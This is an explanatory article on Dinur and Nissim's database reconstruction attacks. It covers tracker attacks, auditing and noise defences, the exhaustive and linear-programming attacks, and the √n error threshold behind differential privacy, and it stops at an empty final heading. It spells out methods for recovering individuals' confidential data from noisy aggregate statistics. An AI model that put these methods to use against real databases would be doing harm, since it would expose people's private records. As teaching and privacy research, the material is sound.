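# Dinur and Nissim's database reconstruction attacks and the origins of differential privacy

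## How statistical databases were protected before 2003

A database reconstruction attack uses published statistics about groups to recover confidential facts about individuals. Statisticians and computer scientists had known for decades that carelessly publishing even a few totals can expose one person's data. In June 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a much broader result in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*. They showed that if a database answers enough questions about totals with too little error, an attacker can recover nearly all of its contents, however the error is produced. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what a system releases, grew out of the work that followed.

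Dinur and Nissim's motivating example is a hospital. Medical researchers need totals, such as the number of smokers among patients with heart disease, but the patients need their own diagnoses to stay secret. So the hospital sets up a *statistical database*, which holds confidential records and answers only questions about totals. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Cynthia Dwork uses the usual name, statistical disclosure control, for the general task of revealing accurate statistics about a set of people while preserving each person's privacy.

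The mathematics requires only a simplified model of the hospital, in which each of n patients has one *secret bit* that the attacker wants to learn, 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The database d is the list of these bits, d₁ to dₙ. A *counting query* is a request for the number of 1s in a chosen group of patients, and the attacker may make k such queries. The answers may be wrong, and the *error bound* E is the largest difference between any answer and the true count. If E is 5 and the true count is 40, the system may return anything from 35 to 45. Random noise, rounding and deliberate falsification all count toward E in the same way.

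Deleting the names from records is not enough to hide whom they describe, because each record still carries an age, a sex, a job and a home district, and few people share all of them. Tables can also be detailed enough to identify people. Nabil Adam and John Wortmann repeat a story from 1963 in the standard survey of the field, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989). The US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 doctors in Illinois. The list had more than two dozen categories, each subdivided by specialty and area, and a reader could work out who some of the doctors were.

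### Restricting the questions

The simplest defence is a minimum group size. The system answers only if the group has at least m members, since a total over one person is that person's record. This can be circumvented by subtracting one permitted total from another. Dorothy Denning and Jan Schlörer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), describe a department with a single female professor. Anyone who has the total salary of all the professors and the total salary of the men can subtract to find hers.

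A designer can respond with a maximum as well, and refuse any group of more than n − m people, because a question about everybody except Mr X is really a question about Mr X. That doesn't help much either. Adam and Wortmann's sample hospital has 310 patients, of whom 147 are women, and exactly one man between 21 and 45 who works for the ABC company. An attacker who knows that Mr X fits this description can ask for three counts:

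- all women, which gives 147;
- all patients who either are women or fit the description, which gives 148, so only one man fits;
- all patients who either are women or fit the description and have schizophrenia.

Mr X has schizophrenia if the last answer is 148 and doesn't if it is 147. Each group holds nearly half the database, so a minimum size of 100 or even 147 would allow all of these questions.

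The women serve here as padding, and the literature calls such a group a *tracker*. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that one tracker can be used against everyone in the database. Any group T with between 2m and n − 2m members will work. To get the total for a forbidden small group C, the attacker asks for the total over everyone in C or T, then for the total over everyone in C or outside T. The sum of the two answers counts the records in C twice and all other records once. The attacker then subtracts the grand total, found by asking about T and its complement separately, to get the total for C. In the paper's example, the database has twelve university employees, the minimum group size is two, and the men are the tracker. The two answers are $119,000 and $90,000. Subtracting the whole payroll of $194,000 from their sum leaves $15,000, the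 salary of the only female computer science professor.

The attacker needs no inside knowledge to build T, and Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases contain one. They concluded that severe size limits would make a database useless for statistics and still not secure the records. Minimum sizes are still used, usually with other protections. For example, the health-data tool described in *Anonymization and visualization of health data and biomarkers* reports exact counts but adapts the resolution of the data so that no count covers fewer than ten people.

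Trackers depend on groups that overlap heavily, which suggests limiting the overlap. *Secure Databases* (1979), by David Dobkin, Anita Jones and Richard Lipton, shows how much protection this gives when the answers are sums of arbitrary numbers, such as salaries. Suppose every group has s members and no two groups share more than r. An attacker with no prior knowledge then needs at least 1 + (s − 1)/r answers to isolate one person's value. To cancel out the other s − 1 people in the first group, the attacker needs each of them to appear in at least one later group, and each later group can include at most r of them.

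If each query covers 100 people and any two queries share at most one person, an attacker needs at least 100 answers to learn one person's value. Dobkin and colleagues described an attack that needs 199 if the database is large enough. If queries can share up to 50 people, the lower bound drops to three. The stricter limit leaves the database able to answer very few questions. Eleven groups of 100 patients, no two sharing more than one, would contain at least 1,100 − 55 = 1,045 different people, so a hospital with 1,000 patients could answer at most ten questions. It also could not publish one figure for all patients and another for the women among them, which is a very common kind of request. A limit on each user's questions also doesn't stop two users from pooling their answers. Denning and Schlörer wrote that the method had "no practical interest".

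Census agencies, which publish fixed tables and don't take live questions, relied on *cell suppression*, leaving sensitive cells blank. Subtraction can reveal these cells too. In Denning and Schlörer's example, one column holds the counts 7, 1, 27 and 3, with a total of 38. If only the 1 is blank, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other counts from the total, so the agency also has to suppress cells that aren't sensitive. Finding the smallest sufficient set of extra blanks takes a great deal of computation.

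### Auditing, and what a refusal gives away

Auditing looked more promising because it takes earlier questions into account. A program logs every question and refuses a new one if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal somebody's value. Such combinations can be hard to spot by eye. Adam and Wortmann give an example with four sums over five people: x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄, x₁ + x₃ + x₅ and x₂ + x₄ + x₅. Adding the last two, subtracting the first two and halving the result gives x₅.

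The best-known program of this type, the "audit expert" that Chin and Özsoyoğlu published in 1982, stores each answered question as a row of zeros and ones and refuses a question if some combination of rows would isolate one person. Adam and Wortmann wrote that it prevented exact disclosure but still allowed good estimates, and they thought it was too slow for all but small databases. They also repeated the objection that an attacker must know exactly who is in each group to use those four sums, and they considered such knowledge rare in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger but weaker for an employer, who may have a staff list.

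Dinur and Nissim found that an auditor's refusals also leak information. Suppose the auditor takes into account that each patient's value is a bit, and refuses any question whose true answer would reveal a patient's bit. An attacker asks for the sum of the bits of patients 1 and 2. A sum of 0 or 2 would reveal both bits, so the auditor refuses. It answers only when the sum is 1, which doesn't show which patient has the 1. The attacker therefore learns from either response whether the two bits are equal.

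Suppose the true database is 0 1 1 0 0 0 and the attacker asks about each adjacent pair in turn. Following its rule correctly each time, the auditor answers for patients 1 and 2, refuses for 2 and 3, answers for 3 and 4, and refuses for the remaining two pairs. The attacker then knows whether each bit matches its neighbour, so only two databases fit: 0 1 1 0 0 0 and the same database with every bit flipped, 1 0 0 1 1 1. For n patients, n − 1 questions cut 2ⁿ possible databases down to two. If the disease is rare, the attacker picks the one with fewer 1s.

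The audit expert avoids this leak because its decisions depend only on the groups, not on the values. But it doesn't account for the values being bits, so it would release a sum of 2 for a pair of patients and reveal that both values are 1. In *Simulatable auditing*, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim (2005) described a form of auditing in which refusals provably leak nothing.

### Changing the data or the answers

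Instead of refusing questions, a database operator can answer them inaccurately. *Data perturbation* alters the records once and computes all statistics from the altered copy. One version, swapping, exchanges values between records, which keeps the important totals roughly right but makes individual records unreliable. The US Census Bureau adopted a form of swapping. *Output perturbation* leaves the records unchanged and alters each answer before release, either by rounding it or by adding a random value, called noise.

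If a system adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can remove most of the noise by repeating the question and averaging the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 1,600 answers has a standard deviation of 0.25, and rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the true count about 95% of the time. The standard remedy is to give the same answer whenever a question is repeated. This is difficult because differently worded questions can pick out the same people, and Denning and Schlörer noted that no efficient method recognises this for arbitrary wording. Some working systems still draw fresh noise. According to *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*, the query tool of the US hospital network ENACT shifts each patient count by up to 10 and rounds it to the nearest five, and the same query can return a slightly different count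 when rerun.

In *Even Data Bases That Lie Can Be Compromised*, DeMillo, Dobkin and Lipton (1978) showed that a series of questions can expose data even when some of the answers are false. Still, by the 1980s researchers placed most of their hope in perturbation. Denning and Schlörer thought that simple size limits combined with simple perturbation could give acceptable security for many applications. Adam and Wortmann were more guarded and wrote that no single method prevented both exact and partial disclosure, but they also preferred perturbation methods. As late as 2000, *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* proposed additive noise as a deterrent to tracker attacks.

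For a noisy database, "secure" mostly meant that users' estimates of its values had high variance. In Adam and Wortmann's definition, a partial compromise of a numerical value occurs when a user obtains an estimate of it whose variance is below a threshold the administrator has chosen. A designer would naturally take this to mean that enough noise makes the system safe.

Dinur and Nissim's counterexample is noise that is large and always even. Suppose the system adds a random even number between −1,000 and 1,000 to every count. The standard deviation is about 578, which would swamp most counts a hospital researcher cares about. But adding an even number never changes whether a count is odd or even. The attacker asks how many women have the disease and gets 512, then asks about the women plus Mr X and gets −87. These answers are useless as counts, but they still show that the true count went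 from even to odd when Mr X joined the group, so his bit is 1. Strictly, Adam and Wortmann's definition does cover this attack, since the parity trick is an estimate with zero variance. But a designer who can compute the variance of the noise still can't compute the variance of every estimate a future attacker might think up.

### Measuring an attack

To prove a theorem about all possible ways of distorting answers, Dinur and Nissim needed a measure of the attacker's success. They used *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two lists of bits differ. The lists 0 1 1 0 0 0 and 0 1 1 0 1 0 are at distance 1. If a database holds one secret bit for each of 1,000 patients, a guess at distance 10 has 99% of the bits right.

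The amount of computation an attack needs also matters. An attack runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and in *exponential time* if it grows like 2ⁿ. For 100 patients, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

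The error E is *o(√n)*, read "little-o of root n", if E divided by √n shrinks toward zero as the database grows. For example, an error of n^(1/3) is o(√n). With a million records, it is 100 and √n is 1,000, a ratio of one tenth, and with a trillion records the ratio falls to one hundredth. An error of √n/10 is too large to be o(√n), because the ratio is one tenth at every database size. Dinur and Nissim's polynomial-time attack works whenever E is o(√n), however the system chooses its errors.

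## The attack that asks every possible question

The √n error level applies to an attacker whose computing time is limited. Dinur and Nissim also considered an attacker with no such limit, who can ask every possible counting query. This attacker can tolerate much larger errors, up to a few percent of the database's size, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The model and its definition of failure

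In the 2003 model, a query can be about any subset of the n bits, and the system must return a number within E of the true count. It may return any such number, and may even use earlier queries to pick the one that would mislead the attacker most. The model excludes size limits and auditors because the system can't refuse to answer.

Dinur and Nissim wanted to prove that systems fail to protect privacy, so they needed only a failure that nobody would dispute. This let them avoid defining privacy, which would have required settling what an attacker may already know and how much more the attacker may learn. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an attacker who correctly guesses the sickle cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database. Most people would agree that this is incompatible with privacy, however they define it.

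Dinur and Nissim call a database *non-private* if, for every constant ε greater than zero, some attacker can almost always output a list of bits with fewer than εn errors. "Almost always" means that, as n grows, the chance of failure shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. This ε limits the fraction of wrong bits and differs from the ε later used in differential privacy. The definition also depends on the attacker's running time, so a database can be non-private against exponential-time attackers and still withstand polynomial-time ones.

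Later authors use the term *blatant non-privacy*, and some of them fix the fraction of bits the attacker must recover. Dwork and colleagues require 90%, and they remark that any other constant close to 1 would have done. Their attacker must also succeed whatever the secret bits are, even if coin flips decided them, so knowing general facts about the population isn't enough. Someone who learns that smoking causes cancer can make a better guess about a smoker's health, even if that smoker was never in the study, and Dwork and colleagues don't count this as a privacy attack.

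### The attack and its proof

The attacker asks all 2ⁿ queries, one for each possible group, and then checks all 2ⁿ possible databases against the answers. For each candidate c, the attacker computes the count c would give for every query and discards c if any count differs from the system's answer by more than E. The attacker can output any candidate that survives. At least one always does, since the real database d is itself a candidate and every answer is within E of d's count.

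Any surviving candidate c is wrong on at most 4E bits. We can prove this by considering its two kinds of mistake separately.

- **False ones** are people whose bit is 1 in c and 0 in reality. The attacker asked about every group, so one query covered exactly these people. Its true count is 0, so the system's answer was at most E. The count in c is the number of false ones, and since c survived, this is at most E above the answer. So c has at most 2E false ones.
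- **False zeros** are people whose bit is 0 in c and 1 in reality. Another query covered exactly these people. The count in c is 0, so the answer was at most E, and the true count is at most E above the answer. So c has at most 2E false zeros.

With n = 100 patients and E = 2, the attacker can rule out any candidate with at least five false ones. When the attacker asks about five of those people, the true count is 0, so the system can't answer more than 2. The candidate's count is 5, which differs from the answer by at least 3, and the allowed gap is only 2. Any remaining candidate therefore has at most four false ones and, by the same reasoning, at most four false zeros, so the attacker gets at least 92 of the 100 bits right. Someone guessing 100 coin flips would match that score less than once in a billion billion tries.

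The attacker never finds out which five people were the false ones, and doesn't need to. The 2¹⁰⁰ queries include the one about those five, so checking the candidate against every answer eliminates it.

*Algorithms and Complexity in Private Data Analysis* (Nikolov and Bannatyne, 2017) gives an even clearer version of the proof, which uses the same two queries against every bad candidate. One covers everybody whose true bit is 1, and the other covers everybody else. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients have the disease. The answer for those 40 is at least 38, so any surviving candidate must give at least 36 of them a 1, which leaves at most four false zeros. The answer for the other 60 is at most 2, so any surviving candidate gives at most four of them a 1. These two answers would be enough on their own, but an attacker who could pick out the two groups would already know the whole database, so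 the attacker asks every question to be sure of including these two.

The proof assumes only that no answer is off by more than E, so the same guarantee holds whether the errors come from random noise, a fixed rounding rule or a deliberate attempt to mislead the attacker. Repeating the same answer to a repeated question, the usual defense against averaging, doesn't help either, because this attacker asks each question only once.

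The attacker doesn't need to know E. In *What is Aggregate?*, a 2021 draft chapter that grew out of a course by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, the attacker chooses the candidate whose largest difference from the answers is smallest. That difference is at most E for the real database, so it is also at most E for the chosen candidate, and the 4E bound still holds.

### How much the attacker learns

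The bound is most informative as a share of the database. Smith (2025), in *In-class Exercises for Lecture 2 (Reconstruction Part 1)*, uses a database of 2,000 people with answers that may be off by 100, or 5% of its size. The attacker then gets at most 400 bits wrong, or 20%, while random guessing would get 1,000 wrong on average. To be certain of recovering 90% of the bits, the attacker needs E to be at most n/40. Once E reaches n/8, the theorem allows half the bits to be wrong, which is no better than the average for random guessing. The 2003 definition covers every ε, so meeting it requires E to be o(n), a vanishing share of the database.

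*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out, as a caution about the whole theory, that several databases can fit the same answers. The number can be large. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients are ill, and the system happens to give exact answers, but the attacker knows only that they are within 2 of the truth. A candidate database then survives if it marks at most two healthy patients as ill and at most two ill patients as healthy, which leaves 1,628,176 candidates. It hardly matters which one the attacker picks, because each is wrong about at most four patients. The caution matters more when an agency has published only a few tables, because the databases that fit them can be very different from one another.

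A system that chooses its errors carefully can raise the attacker's number of mistakes to the limit of 4E. In the example, flipping the bits of four patients who have the disease and four who don't turns the real database d into another database, c. For any query, the counts in c and d differ by at most 4, so the system can answer with the number halfway between them, which is within 2 of both. The attacker then can't tell c from d using the answers, and may output c, which has eight mistakes. A better method of choosing among the survivors wouldn't help much, because any guess differs from at least one of c and d in at least four places.

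Moran and Nesterova (2025), in *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries*, proved a general form of this limit. They treat the 2003 model as one case of a game in which a player tries to locate a hidden point by asking for approximate distances to it. For a broad class of such games, the best error the player can guarantee stays roughly proportional to the error in the answers, no matter how many questions they ask.

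The attacker also can't tell which recovered bits are wrong, which matters most for rare conditions. If only four of the 100 patients have the disease and E is 2, the system can answer every query with half the true count. A candidate in which nobody is ill then survives. It is right about 96 patients but wrong about all four who are ill, the patients whose privacy most needs protecting. With five ill patients, that candidate would be ruled out, because its five false zeros exceed the limit of 2E, which is four. The theorem therefore guarantees the attacker little about who has a condition that affects fewer than about 2E people, and a high percentage of correct bits isn't by itself evidence of harm.

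### Why so many questions are necessary

For 100 patients, the attack takes about 10³⁰ queries, and checking every candidate against every answer takes about 10⁶⁰ steps. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains why no attack can tolerate the same 5% error with far fewer queries.

Suppose the system keeps a random half of the records, discards the rest, and answers every query by counting in the half it kept and doubling the result. This is ordinary survey sampling. With 10,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of a given answer being off by more than 500, or 5% of the database's size, is below three in 100 billion. If the attacker fixes a billion queries in advance, there is at least a 97% chance that every answer will be within that margin. With 100,000 patients, the system could answer 10¹⁰⁰ queries with the same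 percentage accuracy. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with n.

Yet the answers contain no information about the discarded half. If the bits are coin flips, an attacker can do no better than learn the kept half exactly and guess the rest, which gets 75% of the bits right on average. The attack that asks every possible question guarantees 80% at the same error level. Any attack that matches that guarantee must also use exponentially many queries.

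The two results don't conflict, because the half-sample can't stay within 5% on all 2ⁿ queries. One of those queries covers exactly the ill patients whose records the system threw away. The system answers 0, but the true count is about a quarter of the database if half of all patients are ill.

Discarding half the records does not adequately protect patients, because anyone who asks about a single patient and gets the answer 2 knows that this patient is ill. Cohen and colleagues conclude that preventing reconstruction is not the same as preserving privacy. *What is Aggregate?* makes the same argument with a sample of one fifth, which leaves an attacker wrong on about 40% of the bits but gives the people in the sample no protection.

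Filmus, Moran and Nesterova (*Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries*, 2026) found a similar requirement when the secret is a point in n-dimensional space rather than a list of bits. The attacker chooses a direction for each query, and the answer gives the point's position along that direction to within E. With unlimited queries, the attacker can locate the point to within √(2n/(n + 1)) times E, or about 1.4E when n is large. Staying close to this error as n grows requires a number of queries exponential in n. With substantially fewer, the attacker's best guaranteed error grows without limit relative to E.

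No attacker could ask a hospital's database 2¹⁰⁰ questions one at a time, but an agency might unintentionally answer them all by releasing one noisy table from which any researcher could later work out an accurate answer to any question. Dwork and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out a safe table of this kind, even if researchers only ever want a handful of the answers. Because the agency doesn't know which handful, the table has to support all of them. The attacker would still face an impossible amount of computing, which is some protection in practice. Dinur and Nissim's other attack, which uses linear programming, needs far fewer questions and far less computing, but it requires errors well below √n.

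### From numbered bits to real records

In the 2003 model the attacker asks about "patients 3, 17 and 58", but few real systems accept such questions. Cohen and colleagues restate the model in more realistic terms. Each record contains identifying attributes that the attacker already knows and one secret bit. The attacker describes a group by its attributes and asks how many of its members have a secret bit of 1. The attacker can't name anyone, and the system treats all records alike.

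This doesn't limit the attacker as long as no two people have the same attributes. *What is Aggregate?* gives the example of a census block with six residents, three males aged 26, 30 and 46 and three females aged 5, 9 and 34. The question "how many people over 28 have a secret bit of 1?" covers the residents aged 30, 34 and 46. All six ages differ, so each of the 64 possible groups can be described by age. To ask about the youngest and the oldest, the attacker asks about people who are under 8 or over 40. If two residents matched on every attribute, no query could separate them, and the attacker could learn at most how many of the two have a 1. In a large database, most groups would need very long descriptions, which a query system might not accept, although researchers later got around such restrictions in a commercial product.

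The attacker therefore has to know beforehand which combinations of attributes occur in the database. For a full reconstruction, this means knowing the attributes of everybody in it. Adam and Wortmann's doubt about how often attackers know who is in a group also applies here, though Dwork and colleagues note that much of this information may be on people's Facebook pages. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the secret bits beforehand, or anyone's name. They can learn that the 34-year-old woman in a certain block has the disease and find out later who she is.

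An attacker can also target a smaller group, such as one extended family, and then needs to know only that family's attributes. For 20 relatives there are 2²⁰ queries, about a million, which a computer could send automatically. But the attack now works well only if the errors are small compared with 20. If E is 2, up to eight of the 20 bits may be wrong, barely better than random guessing, which gets ten wrong on average. If E is below one half, the attacker can round every answer to the exact count and learn all 20 bits.

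## The efficient attack by linear programming

Asking every possible question about 10,000 patients would take about 10^(3,010) questions. Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs fewer than two million, chosen at random, and uses linear programming instead of searching through all possible databases. However, it requires more accurate answers. The error E must be well below √n, which is 100 for this database.

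### Turning answers into inequalities

If the answers are exact, ordinary algebra can recover the database. Harvard University's *Reidentification & Reconstruction Attacks* (2025), a set of lecture slides, has an example with five people, whose secret bits are x₁ to x₅, and five totals:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2
- x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 1
- x₄ + x₅ = 1
- x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 3
- x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅ = 2

Since x₄ + x₅ is 1, the four-person total of 3 leaves x₂ + x₃ = 2, so persons 2 and 3 both have a 1. The total for persons 1, 2 and 3 then means x₁ is 0, and the total for 1, 3 and 4 means x₄ is 0, so x₅ is 1. With n people, the same approach almost always determines every bit from exact answers about n random groups.

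Noise makes the totals slightly wrong, so the equations may have no solution or a misleading one. The attacker therefore treats each answer as a range. If the system returns 2 and E is 1, the true count is from 1 to 3, which gives two inequalities instead of one equation.

Finding zeros and ones that satisfy a long list of linear inequalities is an *integer program*, and no known method solves all integer programs quickly. Dinur and Nissim avoid this difficulty by temporarily allowing fractional values, so the unknown for whether a patient is ill can be 0.8 instead of 0 or 1. The problem then becomes a *linear program*, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

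### The algorithm

The attack has three steps.

1. Ask t = n(log n)² queries. For each query, flip a fair coin for every patient and include the patients whose coins land heads. Call the groups q₁ to qₜ and the system's answers a₁ to aₜ.
2. Find numbers c₁ to cₙ that satisfy all of these inequalities:
   - 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ 1 for every patient i;
   - aⱼ − E ≤ (the sum of cᵢ over the patients in qⱼ) ≤ aⱼ + E for every query j.
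3. Round each cᵢ. Guess that patient i's bit is 1 if cᵢ is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

With logarithms to base 2, an attack on 10,000 patients requires about 1.77 million queries, each covering about 5,000 people. The attacker can write down all the queries before seeing any answers. If the linear program has many solutions, the attacker can use any of them.

By the theorem, if E is o(√n), this attack makes the database non-private in the 2003 sense, so for any fixed ε the guess almost always has fewer than εn wrong bits.

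### Why the guess is close to the truth

The linear program always has a solution, because the true database d satisfies every inequality. The attack can fail only if a very different list of numbers also satisfies them.

For any query, call the difference between a candidate's count and the true count the *gap*. The true count is within E of the answer. If a candidate solves the linear program, its count is too, so the gap is at most 2E. A larger gap on even one query rules the candidate out. The gap depends on the candidate, the true database and the group, but not on the answer, so the candidate is ruled out however the system chooses its errors within E.

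When the attacker asks every possible question, one of them covers exactly the candidate's false ones and gives the largest possible gap. A random group contains both false ones and false zeros, which partly cancel. Suppose a candidate is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, with 500 false ones and 500 false zeros. A random group contains about 250 of each. Each false one raises the candidate's count by 1 relative to the truth and each false zero lowers it by 1, so the gap is zero on average.

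But the gap is seldom exactly zero. Each of the 1,000 mistakes independently has a 50% chance of being in the group, which gives the gap a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or about 16. If E is 3, a gap above 7 is more than enough to disqualify the candidate, and about 64% of random queries produce one. Balanced mistakes are the hardest to catch. If all 1,000 were false 1s, the gap would be close to 500 on almost every query.

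Dinur and Nissim call the general version of this fact the *disqualifying lemma*. In the lemma, a candidate is far off if more than εn of its values differ from the true bits by at least one third. When E is o(√n) and n is large enough, a random query has at least a fixed probability δ of producing a gap above 2E + 1 for any given far-off candidate, where δ can depend on ε but not on n.

One such query is enough to disqualify a far-off candidate, and the attacker asks many. But the attack has to disqualify all the far-off candidates at once, and there are infinitely many of them because the values can be any fractions.

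The proof deals with this by moving each cᵢ to the nearest multiple of 1/n. No value moves by more than 1/(2n), so no group's count moves by more than one half. If the original candidate had a gap of at most 2E on every query, the adjusted one has a gap of at most 2E + 1, hence the extra 1 in the lemma. The one third also comes from this adjustment. If cᵢ rounds to the wrong bit, it is at least one half away from the truth, and after the adjustment it is still at least one third away. The proof therefore only needs to disqualify the far-off candidates on the grid, which has (n + 1)ⁿ points in total, or about 10^(40,000) for 10,000 patients.

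The next step uses the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances. A far-off candidate is hard to rule out if, for example, it is wrong by only a third on each of 1,000 patients and right about all the others. Its gap has a standard deviation of about 5, and with E = 3 it exceeds 7 on about one query in six. To be cautious, suppose that each query has only a one-in-ten chance of ruling out a far-off candidate. The groups are independent, so the chance that all 1.77 million queries fail to rule out a particular candidate is 0.9^(1,770,000), which is below 10^(−80,000). By the union bound over all 10^(40,000) grid points, the chance that any far-off candidate remains is below 10^(−40,000).

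The chance of failure is at most (n + 1)ⁿ(1 − δ)ᵗ. The first factor grows roughly like 2 raised to the power n log n, and the second shrinks exponentially in t. With t = n(log n)², the bound approaches zero as n grows, for any fixed δ > 0.

A single list of random questions can work against every possible database of a given size. This follows from a version of the proof that considers only lists of zeros and ones, in which Nikolov and Bannatyne apply the union bound to all pairs of databases.

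### Proving the disqualifying lemma

A random quantity can have a large standard deviation and still rarely be large. A lottery that pays a million dollars one time in a million has a standard deviation of about $1,000, yet it nearly always pays nothing. The lemma therefore needs an argument that the gap can't behave like this, and it can't because it is a sum of many independent contributions, one for each patient, none larger than 1.

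*Polynomial-time Attack on Output Perturbation Sanitizers for Real-valued Datasets* (Merener, 2010) pointed out a mistake in Dinur and Nissim's published proof of this step. The proof uses a constant T that must be above 2 at one stage and at most about 0.14 at a later one. The lemma is still true, and Merener proved it with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of a sum of independent quantities can be from a bell curve. A bell curve with a standard deviation proportional to √n has little of its weight within 2E + 1 of zero when E is o(√n).

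Nikolov and Bannatyne's proof is more elementary. They compare the average of the gap's fourth power with the square of its average square. In the lottery, the average fourth power is enormous by comparison, because all the variation comes from one rare event. For a sum of small independent contributions with mean zero, it is at most about six times the square of the average square. By the Paley–Zygmund inequality, such a sum is a reasonable distance from zero reasonably often. For balanced mistakes, they calculate at least about a 15% chance that the gap is a tenth of its standard deviation or more. The true chance is much higher, about 92% on a bell curve, but any fixed positive chance is enough for the proof.

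Merener also worked out an explicit bound on the attacker's chance of failure, but it is too weak to be useful for a database the size of a hospital's. For a guess with at most 10% of the bits wrong, the bound doesn't drop below 1 until the database has about three billion people, even when the answers are exact. That number is so large almost entirely because of a loose constant in the version of the Berry–Esseen theorem that Merener used. The attack succeeds in practice on databases of 100 people, so the constants in these proofs are a poor guide to how large a database must be for the attack to work.

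The new proof reduces the number of queries needed. As n grows, an error that is o(√n) becomes tiny compared with the typical gap between a far-off candidate's answers and the true ones, so the share of queries that fail to rule out the candidate falls toward zero. Merener showed that the attacker needs fewer than n log n queries for large n, and only a fixed multiple of n if E grows no faster than n^(1/3). The attack also recovers values between 0 and 1, such as rescaled salaries, if the attacker skips the rounding.

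### The square-root threshold

If E is 100 instead of 3, the candidate with 1,000 balanced mistakes becomes almost impossible to rule out, because the gap must exceed 200, which is more than 12 standard deviations. The table gives the chance that one random query rules out a candidate with balanced mistakes in a database of 10,000 patients. It counts only gaps above 2E + 1.

| E | Wrong about 1,000 patients | Wrong about 5,000 patients |
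|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 83% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 50 | less than 1 in a billion | 0.4% |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10³⁶ | about 1 in 80 million |

A candidate that is wrong about 5,000 patients is no more accurate than coin flips. Yet at E = 100, there is more than a 95% chance that none of the 1.77 million queries has a large enough gap between the candidate's count and the true count to rule the candidate out. The system can then answer each query with the number halfway between the two counts, and the candidate will satisfy every inequality.

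The threshold is proportional to √n because random mistakes partly cancel. If a candidate is wrong about a fixed share of patients, its number of mistakes grows in proportion to n, but its typical gap grows only in proportion to √n. A candidate wrong about 10% of patients has a typical gap of 16 with 10,000 patients and 158 with a million, so the attacker can tolerate errors about ten times as large in the larger database. The tolerable error still shrinks as a share of the database, since √n is 1% of 10,000 but only 0.1% of a million.

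More queries can make up for a larger E, but the number needed rises very steeply. At E = 25, a query has about a 1 in 900 chance of disqualifying the candidate with 1,000 mistakes, so 1.77 million queries would still disqualify it about 2,000 times. But if half the patients are ill, there are more than 10^(1,400) such candidates, and the attacker needs about three million queries for the union bound to cover them all. At E = 100, the attacker would need more than 10³⁶ queries.

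By the same calculation, when E is below the threshold, the number of wrong bits the attacker has to accept is roughly proportional to E². A candidate with m balanced mistakes has a typical gap of √m/2, which is about 2E when m is 16E². Candidates with many more mistakes than this fail often, but those with far fewer may survive. By contrast, an attacker who asks every question gets at most 4E bits wrong.

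In *The Power of the Dinur-Nissim Algorithm* (2012), Choromanski and Malkin proved that this squared relationship is close to the best possible for any attacker who fixes a polynomial number of questions in advance. A better method could reduce the number of wrong bits by at most a factor of about log n. An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose the bits are coin flips, and the system counts 9,600 patients exactly but, for the other 400, adds half the number who are in the group. For a random group, the error has a standard deviation of only about 7. But the answers contain no information about those 400 patients' bits, so the attacker gets about 200 of them wrong.

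The √n level also matters to statisticians because it is the size of ordinary sampling error. Suppose the 10,000 patients are a random sample from a much larger population in which half the people have the disease. The number of ill patients would vary by about 50 between samples. According to Harvard University's slides, an agency releasing more than n arbitrary or random counts must therefore add at least as much error as sampling already causes. This added error is less of a problem than it may sound for researchers studying the wider population, but it matters more when they want to know about these particular 10,000 people.

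### Databases that withstand the attack

To show that √n is the right threshold, Dinur and Nissim described a database that needs an error E only slightly above √n to resist every polynomial-time attacker. Each bit is set by a coin flip, and the system answers a query with half the size of the group. If the true count differs from that by more than E, the system returns the true count instead, so every answer stays within E.

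With 10,000 patients and E = 400, the chance that the system ever has to return a true count for any of 1.77 million groups fixed in advance is less than one in ten million. All the other answers depend only on the group's size, so neither an attacker nor a legitimate user learns anything about any patient from them. Users could work out these answers without the database, which Dinur and Nissim admit is useless. The example also requires bits that are truly random from the attacker's point of view, which real diagnoses are not.

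Dinur and Nissim's Appendix B describes a less extreme database in what they call the CD model, a form of data perturbation in which users receive the altered copy, as if on a disc, and compute any totals they like. Suppose the operator flips each of the 10,000 bits with probability one quarter. To estimate how many people in a group are ill, a user counts the 1s on the disc, subtracts a quarter of the group's size and doubles the result. For a group of 5,000, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 61, which is accurate enough to distinguish 3,000 ill patients from 2,500. If the true bits are fair coin flips, an attacker trying to recover them can do no better than copy the disc, which has the correct bit for about 75% of patients.

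The errors stay near √n only for groups chosen without looking at the flipped bits. A user who asks about everyone marked as ill on the disc gets an estimate thousands too high.

*What is Aggregate?* uses survey sampling to make the same point about the threshold. With a random half-sample of the 10,000 records, a typical answer about 5,000 people is off by only about 43, yet no attacker can recover the discarded half. So no attack can do much better at this error level.

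None of these examples is a general method for protecting a database. The 2003 paper also shows that noise of about √T protects random databases against attackers limited to T steps. This positive result was a step toward differential privacy.

### Reconstruction as decoding

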